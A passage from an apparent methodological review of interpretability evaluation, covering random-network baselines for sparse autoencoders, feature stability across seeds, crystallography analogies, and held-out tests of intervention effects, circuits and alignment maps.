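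Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the autoencoder instead. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They built three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the directions are random and never change.
- Nearly frozen decoder: the directions start out random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).
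- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine when features are active are random. Training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. Probing measures how well the single best feature sorts texts by properties such as topic and sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing some features can change the model's answer about one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing its answers about others, such as the language spoken there.

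| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini explain 200 features of each version and test each explanation on 50 passages where the feature was active and 50 where it was inactive. The explanations' scores averaged 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the nearly frozen one. One explanation of a baseline feature was "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

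They conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, but that is too strong for some of these results. Across three layers of two language models, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs.

The baselines are also less random than they sound. A score for an explanation depends on when the feature is active, and the encoder was free to learn this in both of the baselines that restrict the decoder. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of the features had explanations that scored above 0.7. Even the nearly frozen decoder can learn a good deal. If r is a random starting direction and t is a useful direction perpendicular to it, the vector

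0.8r + 0.6t

obeys the restriction and still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t. Unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this network typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

A score of 0.90 still means little by itself if a handicapped dictionary gets 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders themselves, and suggest reporting each new design's margin over the baselines. They also consider the objection that features may be meaningful in groups even if they are not individually. When the probe could use the best five features instead of one, the trained dictionaries beat the best baseline by only 3.0 to 7.9%.

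*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses partly trained dictionaries as a milder control. It computes the standard metrics on snapshots saved throughout training and counts a metric as clearly failing if it gets worse as the dictionary improves.

### A test against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so a few were likely to pass by chance.

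*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights, using its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and so did the predictions of a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations for individual components. The probe result is more worrying because the probe passed cross-validation, which tests it on sentences held out from its training, even though the network itself was untrained.

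The remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the accuracy of a probe or the average score of 100 explanations.
2. Compute it for the trained network.
3. Build B random networks of the same design, and repeat the whole analysis on each.
4. Count how many of them do at least as well as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1)

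If the trained network were no different from the random ones, p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, each with B = 100. Probes for film-review sentiment performed well above chance in every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks in any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and is still there after passing through random layers.

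In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings of Pythia-160M accounted for about 45% of the variance before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the final layer, while the trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings. The final trained layers passed the test easily, so the network had learned something about geography beyond what its embeddings held. Comparing the layers only with guessing would have attributed to them even the variance that the embeddings already explained.

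What to randomise depends on the question:

| Randomise | To find out |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Whether the result requires any training |
| All the weights except the token embeddings | Whether it requires more than the embeddings |
| One layer | Whether that layer contributes |
| The encoder or decoder of the autoencoder | Whether the dictionary had to learn its features |

Shuffling the explanations, as in Chen's experiment, tests something else again: whether the sentence matters to the score.

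These controls are better suited to judging a method than a single explanation. A random network has no counterpart to the deadline feature, so that feature can only be compared with other features, and one for the word "trainers" might well score higher. Testing features one by one also takes a lot of computation. To test 1,000 features and keep the overall chance of a false positive below 5%, the simplest correction requires a p-value of 0.00005 for each, which takes 19,999 random networks. For a single feature, it is more informative to check whether it does something the random networks' features do not, such as responding to deadlines expressed in many different words.

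### Explanations that fit equally well

Comparing a trained network with random networks cannot show that two different explanations fit the trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation is that the network computes its output through A, and a rival is that it does so through B.

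| X | A | B | Output | Output with only A working | Output with only B working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both explanations are correct for every possible input, so a larger test set would not help choose between them. A preference for simplicity would not help either, because the two are symmetric, and so equally simple. Which unit the network works through is therefore not identifiable from inputs and outputs, however many are collected. This evidence shows only that either unit is enough. An intervention that forces one unit to a chosen value would settle the question.

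The example belongs to one of four kinds of failure that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes. They differ in whether held-out passages can reveal them:

| Failure | Example | Do held-out passages reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on chance | The label changes with the passages the explainer happened to read | Partly. They reveal overfitting, but not features that depend on the autoencoder's random starting point |
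| Misspecification: no permitted explanation fits well | The feature is too irregular for one sentence | Yes, through low scores on both sets |
| Non-identifiability: rival explanations fit equally well | Two dictionaries describe the same activations | No |
| Mismatch: the test measures something other than the claim | A high score cited as proof that the network reasons about deadlines | No |

Some explanations appear tied only because they were tested on too few kinds of passage. For example, "legal deadlines" and "deadlines of any kind" fit equally well on court records. Testing on new kinds of passage can rule out explanations that fit perfectly but never add any, so a researcher cannot make an explanation unique by testing it on fewer kinds.

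### Features that change and subspaces that persist

Crystallographers assume there is an arrangement of atoms to find, so when two groups published conflicting models of the small subunit of RuBisCO, at least one model had to be wrong. Two dictionaries of features, however, can differ without either being wrong, because there may be several good ways to divide up the same activations.

The simplest check is to train the autoencoder again from a different random starting point, or seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, did this 96 times on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features per dictionary and the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared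 in at most 5%. With longer training, the share of unstable features fell but levelled off at around 8%.

Larger dictionaries tend to be less stable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match in a second run fell from 91.8% for a dictionary of 512 features to 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for a dictionary of 15 features and contrasts this with the roughly 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for large dictionaries.

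The features that reappear also matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features from the reconstruction, then removed four times as many unstable ones because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the network's next-token predictions. Explanations of unstable features used the word "substring" more often than those of stable features (39% versus 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% versus 32%).

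#### Shared subspaces

An unstable feature is not necessarily noise, because the same space can be described with different axes. On a flat map, a place 3 km east and 4 km north of the starting point is also 4.9 km north-east and 0.7 km north-west of it. Both pairs of axes describe the same plane, and neither is more correct. In linear algebra, the plane is a subspace and the axes are a basis for it.

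Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs lie in much the same subspace, although their individual directions differ. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 known features pointed in all directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2.

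Some uses of a dictionary do not depend on individual features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to map a network's internal representations as a whole, and got nearly identical results from three seeds. If the deadline feature proved unstable, a researcher could instead test a claim about the group of features that share its subspace.

#### What stability can show

Stability can distinguish a trained network from a random one, which explanation scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, but explanations could still get high detection scores.

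Feature stability across seeds also bears on Korznikov and colleagues' suspicion that training leaves most decoder directions close to their random starting values. In one of their runs, the directions' similarities to their starting values were still concentrated near 0.8 after a tenth of the training, when reconstruction was almost as good as it would get. If that were still so at the end of training, features would hardly ever match between seeds. Two directions that start out perpendicular, and each move towards the same target until their similarity to their starting value falls to 0.8, end up with a similarity to each other of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Half the features in GPT-2 passed the threshold of 0.7 in nearly every run, so they must have moved much further. The suspicion may still hold for larger dictionaries, which have fewer stable features. By the same arithmetic, a stability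 check would probably detect the frozen and nearly frozen decoders, because their directions would change with every seed.

However, a stable feature can still be the wrong one. Features that occur together in the data do so in every run, so the blended features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found could reappear each time. Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. In the same layer of GPT-2, the older ReLU design had almost no unstable features, but at similar sparsity it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the main design.

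Checking one feature takes fewer than 96 runs, but a handful is weak evidence. If the deadline feature reappears in all of five new runs, the 95% lower confidence limit on its chance of reappearing is only 55%. The limit rises to 86% after 20 successes in a row and to 95% after 59. The researcher should also score the explanation on the matching feature in each run, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 may be active on different passages.

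Retraining the autoencoder, which changes only the description of the network, is enough to test a claim about GPT-2, but a claim about what language models learn in general also requires training new networks. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over networks trained with different seeds treat the differences between them as noise, often without having decided to.

### Realist and pragmatic standards

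Whether instability counts against an explanation depends on what explanations are for. Realists hold that the network carries out one particular computation, which an explanation should describe. Pragmatists want an explanation that helps people predict or control the network, and can accept two different dictionaries if both help.

The realist needs evidence that singles out one answer. The deadline feature should therefore be absent from random networks, reappear in new dictionaries and survive comparison with rival features. If several descriptions remain, the realist has to report them all or make a claim only about what they share. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of what to explain, whether a neuron, a feature or a whole circuit, as a hypothesis. If single features change from run to run but their subspace does not, the subspace may be the better object to explain.

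Someone who wants an alarm for missed deadlines in emails needs only a feature that works on emails, even if another dictionary would have produced different features. But they still need to compare it with a feature from a random network and a search for the word "deadline". If either works equally well, the explanation has added nothing useful.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours the pragmatic view but argues that researchers still cannot choose whichever explanation they like. Once they have fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, which explanation does best is a matter of fact, though there may be a tie. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

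The pragmatic standard seems the sensible minimum for most purposes, because a researcher can meet it for one feature with the data at hand. The realist standard is necessary for claiming that the network itself has a concept of deadlines.

### Local errors in crystal structures

Crystallographers do not rely on the free R value alone either, because it is a single number for a whole structure and a few misplaced atoms barely affect it. Suppose four of the 2,000 atoms in a model are in completely the wrong place, and the free R value would be 20.0% without this mistake. If all the atoms scatter equally and the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives about 20.4% instead. With 1,000 test reflections, the standard deviation from the choice of test set is about 0.45 percentage points, so nobody would notice the increase, even though the four atoms might belong to the drug molecule that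 the researchers wanted to study.

A local check compares the model with the electron density around a few atoms at a time. Kleywegt gives the formula for the real-space R value, which Jones and colleagues introduced in 1991:

real-space R = Σ |ρ_o − ρ_c| / Σ |ρ_o + ρ_c|

Here ρ_o is the density from a map that includes the experimental data, ρ_c is the density computed from the model, and the sums run over the grid points near the chosen atoms. Suppose the model predicts a density of 1.0 at three points. If the map has 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 there, the result is 0.2/6.0, or 0.03. If it has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0, the result is 2.7/3.3, or 0.82, and the atoms are probably in the wrong place. Because the map's phases usually come partly from the model, a good value is weaker evidence than a bad one.

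Crystallographers also check the geometry of each part of the structure, preferably using quantities that refinement did not restrain, such as the twist of a protein's backbone.

The nearest equivalent of the real-space R value for an explanation is a separate score for each kind of passage. Suppose the explanation "deadlines with a date or a number" is right on 182 of 200 sealed passages (91%), and 20 of the 200 give the deadline as a weekday, as in "by Friday". The explanation might be right on 176 of the other 180 passages but only 6 of these 20, and the overall score would hide the difference. The researcher should choose the kinds of passage in advance and collect enough of each.

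Crystallography's geometry checks have no good equivalent for feature explanations, but random networks provide a partial substitute. A researcher can check whether a feature's activations are spread over different tokens more than is typical in random networks. This tests something other than how well the explanation predicts the activations.

### The gap between fit and measurement error

Simulations by Holton and colleagues showed that even good protein models fit their data much worse than measurement error alone would explain. *Experience with exchange and archiving of raw data* gives typical R values of 20–25%, against measurement errors of around 5%, and *The Untangle Challenge for accurate ensemble models* reports that the disagreement between model and data is usually four times the experimental error. Small-molecule crystals do not have this problem, and *A survey of crystallographic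 quality metrics from CIFs* gives a mean R value of 5.4% for their main archive, the Cambridge Structural Database.

Crystallographers disagree about the cause of the gap. *Experience with exchange and archiving of raw data* cites work that attributes most of it to models not properly describing protein motions that are stronger in some directions than in others. *Ten things I 'hate' about refinement* argues that protein crystals are not fundamentally different. Its evidence is that models built from blurred data contain almost no alternative conformations and far fewer water molecules than models built from sharp data, so they probably leave out things that are present in the crystal.

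*The Untangle Challenge for accurate ensemble models* estimates that the signal in the best diffraction data is 100 times the noise, but that the poor fit limits this ratio to about 5 in electron density maps. Weakly bound molecules and rare conformations can therefore be invisible in the maps even when the data contain evidence of them.

Activations are exact, so none of the misfit in explanations of features comes from measurement error. Some of it comes from the dictionary, however. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the trained dictionary explained 85% of the variance in the activations, and even accurate explanations of its features can't account for the other 15%.

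Crystallographers use a difference map to find what their model is missing. The map subtracts the density of the model from the density suggested by the data, and a peak in it may be a water molecule that has not yet been added to the model. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by collecting the passages where an explanation is most wrong and asking the explainer what they have in common. If the answer is "deadlines given as a weekday", the explanation should probably include them.

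## Testing predictions about new interventions

The explanation "deadlines with a date or a number" describes when a feature is active. It would be just as accurate if the feature had no effect on the rest of the network. A claim such as "this feature makes the network write a date" is about what the feature causes, so testing it requires interventions.

Crystallographers seldom need to test predictions about new interventions, because they are looking for a structure and can test it against measured amplitudes without altering the molecule. A low free R value is evidence that a model places the atoms of an enzyme correctly, but it does not show that one amino acid is essential to the enzyme's work. Biochemists test that by replacing the amino acid and measuring what the enzyme can still do. Many claims about neural network features are also about what an intervention would do, because people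 hope to use features to control a network.

### Explanations tested in both ways

In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons on both activity and effects. The activity test used 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's own test. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, and the researchers checked whether sentences containing them activated the neuron. They also searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated it. Precision was 0.64, as mentioned earlier, and only half of the activating phrases fitted the explanation, for an F1 of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.

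To test effects, the researchers swapped activations between prompts. For example, the network should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Other tasks included comparing numbers, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities. For each concept, the researchers ranked the neurons in a layer by how strongly GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept. They then swapped the activations of the top 1%, the top 6% and so on, up to the whole layer.

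On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, with numbers the only exception. Neurons whose activations correlated well with the concept had a much larger effect, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. No single neuron changed the network's behaviour on any task.

This result shows that a score of 0.8 for predicting activations gave almost no information about which neurons to change. Because these explanations were not very accurate, accurate explanations of activity might still predict effects.

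### Activity as a guide to effects

Even a perfect record of a network's activity can be misleading about the effects of interventions. Suppose two internal numbers are always equal in ordinary text, and the network's output depends on only one of them. The other also predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does nothing. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give this example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* and prove in general that records of activations and outputs do not usually determine the effect of an intervention, because the intervention can push activations in a direction that ordinary text never moves them.

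Guo and colleagues also measured the problem in four language models. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistic based on activity ranked one feature first for this task and another 23rd. Removing the first-ranked feature hardly changed the probability, but removing the 23rd-ranked one raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their results, so it is an illustration and not a typical case.

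The gradient gives a much better forecast. It records how quickly the output rises or falls as each internal number changes, and the forecast is

effect ≈ Δ · ∇F

where Δ lists the changes to the activations, ∇F is the gradient, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. If the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of a feature's activation, removing an activation of 5 should lower it by about 1.0.

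When Guo and colleagues removed single features, the gradient's forecast had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. A forecast from a straight-line fit to ordinary activations had the right sign in only 17–35%. This comparison is a little harsh on the fit, because it used only the last token of each prompt and Guo and colleagues counted a forecast of zero as wrong. But the fit also greatly exaggerated the effects of steering, or adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. The gradient's forecasts were typically 3–5% as large as the fit's and closely matched the results of small steering experiments.

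The gradient's forecasts become less reliable as the changes grow. When Guo and colleagues steered by a feature's highest observed activation, the forecast had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the forecast was off by more than half for most features.

Other recent studies also find that activity and effects are only loosely connected:

- *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) selected features that responded strongly when an edited image showed a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian. Amplifying a feature changed braking in the direction its response suggested in 61% of interventions, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The correlation was 0.17.
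- *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) asked AI agents to find features for concepts such as Portuguese. Many of the features they submitted were clearly more active on the right text, but only a small fraction reliably steered the model.
- *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) scores each feature separately for its input and its output. High input scores are typical of early layers, and high output scores appear in later ones.

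The gradient is also a baseline for explanations, since it can be computed without one. An explanation that predicts the right sign on 80% of prompts does worse than the gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute. The explanation could still be useful, because the gradient has to be recomputed for every prompt and does not show why the effect occurs.

### A held-out test for the deadline feature

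In the earlier example, researchers removed the deadline feature on ten court prompts and concluded that it makes the network write dates. A held-out test of this claim could follow these steps:

1. Write down the predicted effect as a number, along with what should stay the same. Hu and colleagues recommend also stating where and when the effect should appear inside the network.
2. Keep back some prompts, some strengths and some kinds of intervention. If the researchers developed the claim by removing the feature, they can test it by halving the feature or adding it elsewhere.
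3. Repeat every intervention with random directions, making the change to the activations equally large.
4. Score the direction of the effect, its size and its side effects separately.

The results in the table are invented. They are changes in the log-odds of a date, averaged over 50 prompts per row. A change of −1 would lower a probability of 80% to about 60%.

| Held-out test | Predicted | With the feature | With random directions |
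|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it on new court prompts | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Halve it on new court prompts | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Remove it on library and email prompts | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Add it to prompts where it is inactive | +1.0 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The claim holds for new court prompts and for a new strength, but it fails on the other sources and when the researchers add the feature. On library and email prompts, the prediction is off by 0.8, while a prediction of no change would have been off by only 0.2. If the researchers then propose that the feature affects fines on library prompts, they need new prompts to test that new claim.

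#### Controls

The random directions matter because almost any disturbance can make a confident prediction less likely. In the table, they also make a date less likely in the tests that remove or halve the feature. Correctly predicting whether a date becomes more or less likely is therefore weak evidence unless the predictions hold more often for the feature than for the random directions. With 99 random directions, a feature with a larger effect than all of them would have a p-value of 0.01.

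However, a random direction may be too weak a control, since it will hardly align with anything the network uses. Other features active on the same prompt provide a stricter test. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses them in a study of multiple-choice questions, steering features by one, two and four standard deviations. The effect grew at each step in 51.8% of the 8,256 pairs of a selected feature and a question, and in 46.6% of the pairs with random active features. The selected features were only slightly more regular than the controls. In nearly half of the selected features' pairs, the effect did not grow steadily with strength, so a test at one strength may not predict the result at another.

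Researchers can also match controls by their effect on the model's output instead of by the size of the change to the activations. *SAEExplainer* (2026) adjusts the strength of steering until the target feature and the random ones change the network's next-token probabilities by set amounts, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same. It then judges an explanation by comparing the text the network writes when steered with the target feature to the text it writes when steered with the random ones. This shows whether the feature has the kind of effect the explanation predicts. Matching the size of the edit shows whether the effect is unusually strong, so a thorough test would match controls both ways.

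An intervention that runs the activations through the sparse autoencoder needs a further control, because the autoencoder does not rebuild them exactly and this alone can change the output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each edited run with one in which the activations pass through the autoencoder unedited. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the autoencoder's error back in.

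#### Side effects

Removing a feature has no effect where the feature is inactive, so the researchers have to check for side effects on prompts that activate it. For example, they can check whether the network still gets the name of the court right. When they add the feature, they can also check unrelated text, such as recipes. *SAEScientist-Bench* scores whether steered answers still follow the user's instructions, because a model that switches to Portuguese as intended may also fail to follow the rest of the request.

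*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict, before any steering, how stable a feature's effect will be across contexts and how far it will spread to other features. It covers 300 features and 2,048 contexts in Gemma-2-2B.

### Statistical tests for circuits

Researchers who study circuits have already turned claims of this kind into formal tests. A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out one task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, describe five tests. Three of them compare a circuit with an ideal:

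- Equivalence: the circuit alone and the whole network outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: after the circuit is removed, the performance of what is left is unrelated to the performance of the whole network.
- Minimality: the circuit has no connections that matter as little as ones added at random.

The other two tests compare the circuit with 100 random circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour better than the random circuits do, and the partial necessity test checks whether removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit.

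Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. The two from networks compiled from known programs passed all three ideal tests. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained networks. Of these, the circuit that continues repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, the one that completes code documentation passed only minimality, and the two from GPT-2 Small passed none. Yet the GPT-2 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the network. A circuit can therefore be far better than chance and still be an incomplete account of how the network performs the task.

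Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it only means that the test found no clear difference. A small sample makes a pass more likely, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

The results from Shi and colleagues also show why the test should include several kinds of intervention. To remove part of a network, a researcher has to replace its activations with other values. When Shi and colleagues used activations from a slightly altered prompt, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire network. This strange result disappeared when they used zeros instead.

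They add that circuits are not robust to changes in the experimental set-up. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise reports, citing a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, that circuits vary with minor experimental choices. Researchers would therefore do well to repeat the search with different prompt samples and settings, and to report how much the result changes.

### Compensation after removal

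Removing a feature may have little effect even if the network normally uses it. Suppose that removing the deadline feature lowers the log-odds of a date by 1.0, and a later layer then restores 0.8. The log-odds fall by only 0.2 overall, so the feature looks unimportant. Hu and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that later parts of a language model partly make up for the removal of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The amount of compensation varied between inputs, so an average over prompts can hide it.

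A small effect from removing a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use it. Researchers can check for compensation by measuring the change immediately after the feature's layer, or by holding later components at their original values. If the effect then grows to the predicted size, the prediction was right about the feature's direct contribution but wrong about the final output.

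### Paths that are normally idle

The opposite mistake is also possible, because an intervention can produce an effect through a path that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network. It copies its input x into two of three hidden units, giving (x, 0, x), and its output is

2h₂ + h₃

The output therefore equals x. The unit h₁ is disconnected from the output, and h₂ is always zero. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces part of its hidden state with values from a run on 5.

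| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₃ copied from 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the direction h₁ + h₂ copied from 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last intervention works because h₁ differs between the two inputs, and copying the combined direction spreads that difference to h₂, which can affect the output. Anyone who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network stores its input in h₁ + h₂. Testing new inputs would not reveal the mistake, because the intervention works for every pair of numbers.

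Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go out together and John then hands something over, so the next word should be "Mary". They trained a direction in one layer so that copying it between sentences would make the network prefer the wrong name. Copying it reduced the preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output. Copying the whole layer, a different kind of intervention, exposed the problem by making the preference slightly stronger. A direction trained on the network's running sum of activations passed the same test of removing the part that could not affect the output, with reductions of 140.7% before and 127.5% after.

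Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the check to h₃ in the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the obviously correct direction. Part of h₃ lies along a combination of h₂ and h₃ whose effects cancel out. Without that part, copying from 5 to 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only a fifth of the effect remains, so h₃ also fails the check. They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information.

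They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because copying the direction made the network choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably overfit, and argue that researchers should train on many examples and test on others.

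The two sides mostly agree on the algebra. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the tiny network are artificial, because rotating its axes would swap the roles of the directions. The reply makes a convincing case that failing the check does not prove a direction wrong. But it does not remove the practical concern about GPT-2, where copying a whole layer had almost none of the effect of copying one direction inside it. Held-out prompts are enough to test whether an intervention changes the output, but to claim that the network normally works this way, researchers also need to show that the path is active in ordinary runs.

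### Alignments that fit random networks

Some researchers make the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test it, they train an alignment map, which transforms the network's activations so that one part of the result stands for a variable in the algorithm. They then swap that part between inputs and count how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

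Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this test means little if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map aligns the two. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe such an alignment as a form of extreme overfitting.

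Their experiments raise a more serious problem for held-out testing. On sentences like the ones about Mary and John, flexible maps predicted the effects of held-out interventions with 100% accuracy in language models with random weights. Flexible maps also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

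The flexible maps made correct predictions on new examples, so they had not overfitted in the usual sense. They had probably learned to do much of the computation themselves, using information about the sentence still present in the random activations. Running the same analysis on a random network exposed the problem, but testing on more held-out prompts would not have.

This problem affects the deadline feature much less if its direction comes from a sparse autoencoder trained without the results of interventions. The researchers can still choose the strength, the layer and the wording of the claim, but they have no flexible map to train. If they train a direction or a map on the effects they want to explain, they should train another in the same way on a random network and report both held-out scores.
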